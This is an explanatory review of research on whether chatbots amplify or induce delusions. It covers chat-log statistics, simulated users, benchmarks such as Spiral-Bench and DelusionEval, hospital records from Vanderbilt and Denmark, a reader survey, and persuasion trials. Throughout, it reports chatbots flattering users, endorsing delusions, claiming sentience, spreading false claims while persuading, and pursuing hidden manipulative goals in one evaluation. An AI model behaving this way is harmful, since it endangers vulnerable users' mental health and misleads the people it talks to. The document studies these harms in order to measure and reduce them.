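Mehta and colleagues rely on Granger causality, a weak form of causal evidence. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. A real cause should pass this test, but things that aren't causes can pass it too. The researchers note that an experiment would provide better evidence, but that trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

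The labels could produce a false result. Suppose Ruth writes that the invoice numbers "keep lining up", and the labeling model doesn't count this as delusional. The chatbot replies that somebody is sending her a message, which does count. Ruth answers that she knows, which also counts. In the statistics, the chatbot would appear to have led Ruth to the delusion, although she may have already believed it and the chatbot may have only understood what she meant.

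Errors like this are probably common. According to most human raters, about a third of the user messages that the labeling model flagged as delusional were not, and the model missed about a fifth of those that were. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. The labels also don't measure belief, since someone who repeats a theory more often isn't necessarily more convinced of it.

The model also can't show who started a delusion, because it resets every influence to zero at the beginning of each conversation. It treats a user who was already convinced the night before as if they were starting fresh.

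The other weakness is the sample. All 19 people had suffered some kind of delusional episode and volunteered their logs for research on chatbot harm. Neither paper has a comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots for as long and stayed well. Without one, we can't say whether praise in 65% of replies is unusual. A comparison group would also show whether healthy users resist the chatbot's pushes or receive fewer of them.

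### Simulated users from Reddit

Simulated users avoid the ethical problem and make comparison groups easy to create. In *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from old Reddit posts. One group was based on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group was based on people who posted about subjects such as cooking, physics and home repairs and had never taken part in the mental health forums. The researchers matched the two groups on how much they posted and their general writing style.

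GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated each user based on five of that person's posts. It then talked to GPT-5, Llama or Qwen for 34 turns. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 by how much it resembled posts from the forums on paranoia and similar experiences.

The score rose by about 0.02 per turn among the simulated users with a history of such posts and fell slightly among the others. This pattern appeared with all three chatbots and at different conversation lengths.

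This is what the amplification view predicts. The same chatbots talked to both groups, and delusional language grew only where there was already some. If chatbots readily gave delusions to anyone, the cooks and engineers should have drifted toward delusion too.

The rise in scores among the vulnerable simulated users still depended partly on what the chatbot said. In another set of conversations, the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. It became more cautious, and the vulnerable group's scores fell.

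But a simulated user has no beliefs to change, and GPT-5-nano was only imitating a style. The comparison was also less even than it looks, because each conversation began with a post typical of the person being imitated. Someone who opens with a question about cooking gives a chatbot little chance to suggest that reality is a simulation. A fairer test of whether chatbots induce delusions would have that same user ask about simulation theory, as Eugene Torres did.

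The score may also partly measure subject matter, as Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the forums concern depersonalization and derealization, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings but usually know that the feeling is misleading. A conversation about these experiences could score highly without containing any delusions.

Simulated users may also be too easy to talk to. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that the simulations tended to lack the friction that real people bring. The real conversations were mostly about practical tasks, but the problem is likely to be worse with delusions. If a simulation leaves out doubts and second opinions like those Brooks sought, it can't show how easily a real person would be persuaded of a delusion or persuaded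 out of it.

### The same messages, different chatbots

Another way to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's is to send the same messages to different chatbots. If chatbots merely reflected their users, the replies should be much the same.

Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, was one of the first attempts to measure how strongly chatbots reinforce delusions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that it runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, plays an open-minded and easily influenced "seeker". The article gives first safety scores ranging from 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to over 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, which may have raised its own score.

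In *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation*, Tim Hua (2025) had chatbots talk to simulated users with psychotic personas and found an equally sharp contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one user's ideas "a Copernican-level shift in perspective for the field of AI safety". Kimi K2 told a user, "What you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help." Kimi K2 was blunt here but plays the gullible seeker in Paech's test, so a model's credulity seems to depend heavily on the role it is given.

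In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Spiral-Bench by hand. Research assistants pasted the seeker's messages into ChatGPT itself and graded the replies, instead of relying only on the version OpenAI offers to programmers. They found about three times as much bad behavior in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, which supports Paech's ranking without depending on GPT-5's judgment. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply.

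Their other findings are reasons not to read too much into any ranking. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly in the programmers' version as in ChatGPT. The programmers' version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August 2025, but by October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The seeker was also not very lifelike. In one conversation it finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting, with reports from the ambulance and the hospital.

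The grading scheme that Kirgis and colleagues used also makes it hard to distinguish amplification from induction. It has a single category, "delusion reinforcement", for both treating a delusional premise as true and introducing problematic ideas. A chatbot that only agrees and one that invents new conspiracies can therefore get the same score.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with real people instead of a simulated seeker. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions and had newer models reply at each point. Every model received the same user messages and the same earlier replies from the original chatbot. Another model then judged whether each new reply contained delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

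Grok 4.20, in a version without extended reasoning, showed delusional behavior in about 70% of replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for its smaller version. GPT-4o reached 50% when the researchers ran it again. The original chatbots had scored 86%, but that figure is high because the researchers had deliberately chosen stretches that showed harmful behavior. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32%.

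Longer histories increased delusional behavior. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way. The researchers themselves changed how much of the conversation the chatbot could see, so this is stronger evidence than the statistical model of the logs that long conversations cause the behavior.

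Some models seem to go along with users because they treat the conversation as fiction. A Qwen model, replying to a user who talked about AI sentience, first wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. The model was continuing a story the conversation had already set up, but the user may not have known it was a story.

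Together these tests show that a chatbot does more than reflect its user. The same words from the same person led one model to endorse a delusion most of the time and another to do so rarely. The user's vulnerability can't explain that difference, so what a chatbot adds depends a great deal on how its developer built it.

The tests are much less informative about what users would have believed. In DelusionEval, no user saw the new replies, and each test continued with the original conversation whatever the new model had said. A more skeptical reply might have ended the delusion, started an argument or sent the user to a more agreeable chatbot. The individual cases are mixed. A better answer from Gemini led Brooks to abandon his theory, but Ms. A, who was looking for her dead brother, relapsed while using a less encouraging version of ChatGPT.

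## What patients' histories show

Medical records can show whether a person had been psychotic before, which chat logs usually don't. In the largest hospital study so far, most of the patients were psychotic for the first time. If nearly everyone affected had already had a known psychotic illness, there would be little reason to think that chatbots make healthy people ill.

### Vanderbilt's 28 patients

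Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed a rise in patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues therefore searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They excluded notes unrelated to AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 73 patients with a median age of 32. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

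In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read patients' notes and sorted the patients into three groups. They judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. In *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, the Russian science journalist Лищук (2026) reports what share of each group was having a first episode of psychosis.

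| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use made symptoms worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Harmless chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 61% is significantly higher than either of the other figures, but it comes from only 28 patients, so the margin of error runs from about 42% to 76%.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in these 28 cases, using a scheme that John Torous of Harvard helped to devise. They called it an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Although 17 patients were in a first episode, the raters thought a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only the three catalyst cases. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of such patients in his own clinic but it never came,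 and that he feels comfortable calling catalyst cases very rare.

The gap between 17 and three arises because people can have symptoms before their first episode brings them to a doctor. At most 11 of the 28 patients had been psychotic before, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have been first episodes. The raters evidently thought these patients were already becoming ill when the chatbot made things worse. Torous reserves "amplifier" for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so the Vanderbilt team must have used the word more broadly. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system, and doctors' notes may not show whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first.

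Some of the patients with a first psychotic episode had probably already received treatment for something else, such as depression. The 28 patients did not differ significantly from the other groups in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts, though with groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up.

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712 people in the records, or about 1 in 7,700. This is a minimum, since the search could find only patients whose chatbot use doctors had recorded. It also doesn't measure a chatbot user's risk of psychosis, because many people in the records may never have used a chatbot.

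The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 23 of the 40 months they studied fell after the release, so there were roughly four or five times as many cases per month as before. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to read about "AI psychosis" and may have asked about it more often. The timing is consistent with harm from GPT-4o but isn't strong evidence of it.

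### Why a first episode fits both views

Schizophrenia and related illnesses usually follow a period of milder symptoms, typically in a person's late teens to mid-twenties. A young man in this period might sleep badly and begin to feel that ordinary events carry messages. If he asks a chatbot about these events every night and is later admitted to hospital, his doctors will record a first episode linked to a chatbot. They would record the same thing if he had been well until a chatbot talked him into a delusion.

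Sheffield favors the explanation that the first symptoms appear before the chatbot use, and that the chatbot then does harm. She told Psychiatric News that developing psychosis is confusing, and that people in its early stages are drawn to AI because they are "hungry for answers".

The case of Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, would also count as a first episode. A rater might call her chatbot an amplifier or a catalyst depending on whether her doctor had asked about her old hunch.

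Age may also explain part of the Vanderbilt result. The patients whose symptoms a chatbot had worsened were significantly younger than the others, and younger patients are more likely to be in a first episode and may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data suggesting that as many as 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. Even if chatbots had no effect on their users, we would expect many people having a first episode to use them.

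How doctors take notes could widen the gap further. A doctor meeting a newly psychotic patient asks what changed in recent months, and the patient may well mention a chatbot. Harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, seems more likely to come up with someone who has been in treatment for years, which could explain why so few of the harmless users were in a first episode.

There is some direct evidence that people with early symptoms use chatbots more heavily. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analyzed 952 responses from a July 2025 survey of 18- to 25-year-olds in the United States. Participants answered a 21-item screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing those experiences were. High scorers were no more likely than low scorers to have tried generative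 AI. Among people who had tried it, though, 22% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers. High scorers in this group were also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day, and more likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

However, high scorers were not significantly more likely to spend over half an hour in a typical session. This is a little surprising, because very long conversations are common in the reported cases. Perhaps the people who fall ill are unusual even among those at risk, or perhaps the very long sessions begin only after the illness has begun.

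The survey measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so it can't show that the symptoms came first, and chatbots might have raised some people's scores. The questionnaire also gave high scores to 28% of the sample, only a small fraction of whom will ever become psychotic. Between 13% and 31% of the high scorers agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences with AI, but people can agree with a statement in an online survey without having a delusion.

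### Ten million Danish notes

Before the Vanderbilt study appeared, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had searched psychiatric records from across the Central Denmark Region. According to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, the records included more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT".

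The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read each note independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found possible harm in 38 patients. The most common kind was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. In six cases, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients had used it to count calories in ways that fed an eating disorder. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

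Eleven patients out of 54,000 is about 1 in 4,900, the same order of magnitude as Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700. Both figures include only cases in which a patient mentioned the chatbot and a doctor chose to record it. Notes about possible harm became more frequent over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says he expects that many more cases have gone undetected.

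These notes support the amplification view more than the induction view, but mainly because they come from a psychiatric service. A delusion can worsen only if the patient already has one, and such a service never sees people who picked up a strange belief from a chatbot and recovered at home, as Allan Brooks did. The researchers also accept that the patients might have become worse without a chatbot.

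### Alexander's survey of his readers

Scott Alexander tried to count cases outside hospitals by asking readers of Astral Codex Ten about people they knew. He didn't say in advance what the survey was about, to avoid attracting readers with a story to tell. The main question was whether the respondent or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% of the 4,156 respondents said yes.

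Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, for a total of 150 people. The respondents were therefore reporting on about 623,400 people, and they described 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year when he ran the survey in 2025, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

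He tested the method on questions with known answers, by asking respondents how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin. The survey gave 1.2% for Michaels, against a true US figure of 1.3%, and 0.3% for twins, against 0.4%. This is good evidence that readers can count their acquaintances. It is much weaker evidence that they can recognize psychosis in a co-worker, who may be hiding it.

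Sixty-six responses were clear enough to classify. Alexander set aside six that did not sound psychotic, such as those about friends who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness diagnosed before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now odd ideas but no clear psychosis | 16 |
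| No known risk factor, and now clearly psychotic | 6 |

The risk factors included drugs that can cause psychosis, an obsession with conspiracy theories, post-traumatic stress disorder and borderline personality disorder. The six people in the last row make up 10% of the cases, so Alexander put the rate of AI psychosis in the strict sense at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of his first estimate.

These numbers are closer to Vanderbilt's than they first appear. If we leave out the 16 people who only became eccentric, and assume that everyone with a risk factor did become psychotic, 25 of the remaining 44 (57%) had no known earlier psychosis. Vanderbilt's figure is 61%, although the two methods have little in common. With so few cases in each, the similarity could be due to chance.

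Both of Alexander's estimates are rough, as he acknowledges. His readers use AI more than most people and are more open to speculative ideas, but they are also better educated and know more about how AI works. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, but he has no data to show it. The broad estimate includes people who were never psychotic. The strict one is based on six descriptions by acquaintances, and Alexander counted a person as free of risk factors if the respondent didn't mention any, even though few people know whether, for example, a friend's uncle had schizophrenia.

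ChatGPT had about 700 million users in July 2025, according to Buck and Maheux. Even the strict rate, one in 100,000, would amount to 7,000 of them a year.

### Whether psychosis has become more common

If chatbots were making large numbers of healthy people psychotic, the number of new cases should be rising. But it was already rising among young people, one of the groups that use chatbots most. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports on a study of more than 12 million people born in Ontario, Canada, between 1960 and 2009. From 1997 to 2023, the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20, while it was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50.

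ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots can explain at most the very end of this increase. Daniel Myran, who led the study, said in a news release quoted by Pharmacy Times (2026) that the cause is unknown and that drug use is a leading possibility. Because of this trend, later studies that simply compare teenagers before and after 2022 would probably show a rise even if chatbots had no effect.

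The effect may also be too small to see in population figures. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* cites a study of 14- to 25-year-olds in Montreal in the mid-2000s, which found 82.9 new cases of schizophrenia and related disorders a year per 100,000 men and 32.2 per 100,000 women. The average is about 58 if there are equal numbers of men and women. Alexander's strict rate would add one case per 100,000, an increase of less than 2%. The 60% rise in Ontario averages about 1.8% a year, so if chatbots were causing psychosis at the strict rate, the increase would look like one more year of the existing trend.

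A sharp jump in new cases would be strong evidence that chatbots induce delusions, and the Ontario data end too early to rule one out. But if the national totals barely change, that will show only that chatbot-induced cases are uncommon.

### Two causes of the same episode

When Alexander moved from the loose rate to the strict one, he removed the 19 people who had a risk factor but no earlier psychosis. This is reasonable for counting healthy people who became psychotic. But treating the strict rate as the rate at which chatbots cause psychosis would wrongly assume that all 19 would have become psychotic anyway. Most people who have post-traumatic stress disorder or follow conspiracy theories never become psychotic.

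Psychiatrists are used to illnesses that need more than one cause. Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan, says in the Michigan Medicine article that psychosis often starts when a triggering event happens to someone who is already vulnerable. The trigger might be a strong drug, a breakup or a sudden death. An invented example shows why finding a vulnerability doesn't rule out a trigger as a cause. Suppose the yearly number of psychotic episodes per 100,000 people is as follows, and that vulnerability and chatbot use cause all the differences.

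| | No heavy chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 20 | 100 |

Suppose that among 100,000 vulnerable people who use chatbots heavily, 100 have an episode in a year. Without the heavy use, 20 would have had one, so 80 of the 100 cases depended on it. Without the vulnerability, two would have had one, so 98 cases depended on the vulnerability.

The two numbers add up to 178, which looks like an error but isn't, because most cases count toward both. If heavy use never prevents an episode, the 100 cases break down like this:

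- 79 needed both the vulnerability and the chatbot
- 19 needed only the vulnerability
- 1 needed only the chatbot
- 1 needed neither

A psychiatrist might find a vulnerability in all 100 patients, and that vulnerability would matter. But the chatbot also contributed, because 80 of these patients would have stayed well that year without it.

The same thing happens in a more realistic mix of people. Suppose 5% of a million heavy users are vulnerable. At the rates in the table, 50 of the vulnerable users and 19 of the others have an episode each year. About 50 of these 69 episodes would not have happened without heavy chatbot use. But a hospital that treated all 69 people would find a vulnerability in nearly three-quarters of them, and its doctors might well say, as Keith Sakata did of his 12 patients, that people come in with vulnerabilities and AI isn't the cause.

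These results follow only because the example assumes that chatbots cause the extra episodes. Real figures could look the same even if chatbots caused none. If people who are falling ill start talking to chatbots all night, episodes will be common among vulnerable heavy users even if the conversations are harmless, and taking the chatbots away would prevent none of them. We can't tell how many episodes would not have happened without a chatbot until we know how much of the heavy use is an early symptom.

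A relapse can also depend on a chatbot without the chatbot having persuaded the patient of anything. Torous describes a patient whose illness is under control until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake every night. The relapse might not have happened without the chatbot, but the lost sleep could have caused it whatever the chatbot said. Some of the 80 cases in the example could be like this, and we couldn't use those cases to judge how well chatbots change minds.

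### A study that could separate the views

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard asks clinicians to publish more case reports. These can show how a delusion developed, but not what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot. Tong and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Shah and Morrin also call for such studies and want them to cover whole populations.

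The most useful study would recruit people before they became heavy chatbot users. Researchers would record any unusual ideas they already had and how firmly they believed them, along with their family history, sleep and drug use. They would then collect chat logs and repeat the interviews about once a month. If Ruth had taken part, the researchers would have recorded that she was 20% sure of her hunch about the invoices, and the logs would show whether she or the chatbot first mentioned a foreign intelligence service.

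Even at the highest rate in the invented table, researchers recruiting from the general public would need to follow 100,000 people for a year to observe 100 episodes. Starting with clinics for people with early symptoms would be more practical, because a much larger share of their patients go on to develop psychosis.

Following people over time would show whether the chatbot use or the delusions came first, but a hidden early illness could still be causing both. Random assignment would solve this problem. Østergaard has also recommended controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behavior affects symptoms, according to Petrova. Researchers could do this without having to make anyone worse. They could recruit high-risk volunteers who already use chatbots, then randomly choose half to get a chatbot that agrees less readily or help using chatbots less.

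If heavy use is only a symptom, both halves should fare equally well. If chatbots amplify delusions, people who began with an unusual idea should hold it less firmly in the half with the more skeptical chatbot, while people who began without one should do about the same in either half. If chatbots also create delusions, fewer people who began without an unusual idea should develop a delusion with the more skeptical chatbot. Researchers could then use the logs to help determine whether the user or the chatbot had supplied the idea.

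A trial of this kind would leave out healthy people, who matter most to the induction view. The best opportunity to study them may come when a company changes its model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its overly flattering update in 2025. Early illness can make someone use a chatbot more, but it doesn't affect when the model changes. Researchers could check whether first episodes among heavy users rose or fell after such changes, compared with people of the same age who rarely used chatbots. They would need monthly counts of heavy users from OpenAI or another developer, and hospitals that routinely ask new patients which chatbot they use.

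## How strong a persuader the evidence makes a chatbot

Researchers have run large experiments in which chatbots try to change healthy people's minds about conspiracy theories and politics. The results help show whether a chatbot can persuade someone who doesn't already agree with it, which chat logs and medical records don't settle.

In most of these trials, researchers randomly assign which side the chatbot argues. Suppose 1,000 people are unsure whether NASA faked the moon landings. A computer randomly picks half to hear a chatbot argue that it did, and the other half hear the opposite case. The two halves will start out much alike in how suspicious they are, how well they sleep and how many have an undetected predisposition to psychosis. If their beliefs differ afterwards, those traits can't explain it, so the chatbot's arguments must have caused the difference.

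In a trial that randomly assigns which side a chatbot argues, each half of the participants shows roughly what the other half would have believed if the chatbot had argued the opposite side. A case report has no such comparison. Random assignment also rules out pure sycophancy, because the side the chatbot argues doesn't depend on what the participant thinks. A trial can therefore show that a chatbot led some people to beliefs they would not otherwise have reached, but it can't identify those people.

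### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A 2024 trial led by the psychologist Thomas Costello found that a chatbot could argue people out of conspiracy theories they believed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could also argue people into believing conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory.

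The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Participants' belief in their theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Some newer models had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1.

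Part of such a change could come from how researchers measure belief. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the debunking trial, points out that explaining a belief can expose gaps in a person's understanding, so people may rate a belief differently after explaining it. But that would affect both groups equally, and here the groups ended up about 26 points apart.

These results do not clearly show that a chatbot can induce a belief. The participants chose the theories themselves and started near the middle of the scale, so the chatbot did not introduce an idea or overcome firm disbelief. A defender of the amplification view could say that a person at 55 already has some reasons to believe and some to doubt, and that the chatbot strengthened whichever ones it was told to.

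The new beliefs yielded to evidence, so they were not delusions either. After the main experiment, the researchers spoke to participants who had heard the chatbot argue for a theory. They told them that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government was using chemtrails to control behavior, was 99% sure after talking to GPT-4o, and dropped to 10% after the correction. Allan Brooks similarly gave up his theory of numbers after Gemini argued against it.

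### People who start on the other side

Political experiments provide a harder test, because many participants begin by disagreeing with the chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were British adults, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes. On average, participants whom a chatbot tried to persuade ended up 9.4 points closer to its position, on a 100-point scale, than those who had no persuasive conversation.

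People who had disagreed at the start moved further, by 15.2 points. If chatbots could only strengthen what people already think, this figure should have been about zero. Opponents have more room to move than people who already agree, so the difference doesn't mean they are more gullible. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and opponents by 26.5.

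The chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Giving it personal details about the participant added less than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by finding each person's weakness, at least in a short conversation about politics. The information did not have to be accurate, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims.

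In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot. Human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%, depending on the group. Some of the people who switched may have moved only from just below the midpoint of the scale to just above it, and some would have crossed it by chance. But chance can't explain the size of the gap between chatbots and humans.

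The chatbots' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a chatbot write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured something close to the distinction between amplification and induction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favor one of two investment funds. Among the 10,101 participants, they counted how many who already agreed or were neutral became more convinced, and how many who disagreed changed sides. A comparison group read one-sided information on cards.

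On public policy and finance, the chatbot did better than the cards at both winning over opponents and strengthening the views of people who agreed. On health, where people chose between two invented supplements, it won over more opponents than the cards did only when the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. When it had the goal but no such instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who agreed, so strengthening a belief is not always the easier task.

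Together these experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can do more than amplify, at least for opinions about policy and money. But most people hold such opinions loosely. Someone who comes to believe they are a prophet has changed their mind far more than someone who changes their view of a tax, because the new belief contradicts much of what they know about themselves.

### Chatbots that only agree

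Other experiments test amplification directly by having a chatbot support whatever the participant already thinks. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In that experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with a chatbot that challenged their views, and a third with GPT-4o as it normally behaves. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

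The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. In the third experiment, agreement made attitudes more extreme only when the chatbot also supplied facts supporting the user's side. Validation without facts mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

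An ordinary chatbot can still make people overconfident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants used a chatbot to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. The model kept producing examples that fit each person's guess and seldom any that would have tested it, much like a model the researchers had told to confirm the guess. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user became certain of falsehoods in a similar way.

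One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants. They found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they had been in the right.

A chatbot that argues for a position therefore seems to move people further in one conversation than a chatbot that agrees with them. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different measures and people who already hold a view have less room to move toward it. But participants in Rathje's experiments chose agreeable chatbots over challenging ones and thought the agreeable ones were unbiased. An agreeable chatbot that moves someone 3 points every night could eventually matter more than a chatbot that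 argues and moves them 10 points once, but no experiment has tested whether the small shifts add up.

### Distance, share, direction and action

Suppose two chatbots each raise belief in a claim by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale among 100 people. The first moves everyone by 10 points. The second takes ten people from complete disbelief to complete certainty and has no effect on the other 90. The first chatbot might swing an election, while the second might leave some of those ten people needing psychiatric care.

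Persuasive power therefore needs at least four measures: how far people's beliefs shift, what share of people change their beliefs, who controls the direction of the change, and whether people act on the new belief. The delusion cases and the experiments look very different on all four.

The people in the delusion cases moved much further than the average participant in Costello's first experiment. Moving by that average amount, from 55 to about 69, multiplies a person's odds that the theory is true by about 1.8. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies them by 9,801. The person who became almost certain about chemtrails multiplied their odds by about 100 in one conversation, but that result was extreme.

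The persuasive effects in the experiments also shrink with time. In the 2025 political study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a delusional user who talks to a chatbot every night leaves the belief no time to fade.

The experiments show much more persuasive power when it is measured by the share of people affected. Chatbots converted nearly half of the opponents they talked to, while the counts from hospitals and from Scott Alexander's survey suggest that delusions affect perhaps one person in several thousand. Even in the experiments, large changes in belief were uncommon. In Costello's first experiment, 7% of the people who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points toward it, and 16% of those who heard the case against it moved at least 40 points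 away, so very large changes were more often toward the truth.

Random assignment can test whether the chatbot or the user determines which way beliefs change. If a chatbot merely follows its users, groups assigned to hear opposite sides should end up with the same beliefs. In Costello's first experiment, the groups ended up 26 points apart. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgments, which shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for and were still different two weeks later.

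A large change in belief doesn't by itself show that the chatbot controlled it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied chatbots with manipulative aims and found that people's beliefs shifted by nearly 16 points on average. That average doesn't account for the direction of each shift, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's goal counts as much as one who moved just as far toward it.

In the delusion cases, people's beliefs changed a lot, with little sign that anyone chose the new beliefs. Of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. It is hard to think of a goal that all of these beliefs would serve. However, these chatbots had no instructions to promote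 a particular belief, so the lack of steering is weak evidence that chatbots can't steer people's beliefs. The experiments show that they can when someone tells them to.

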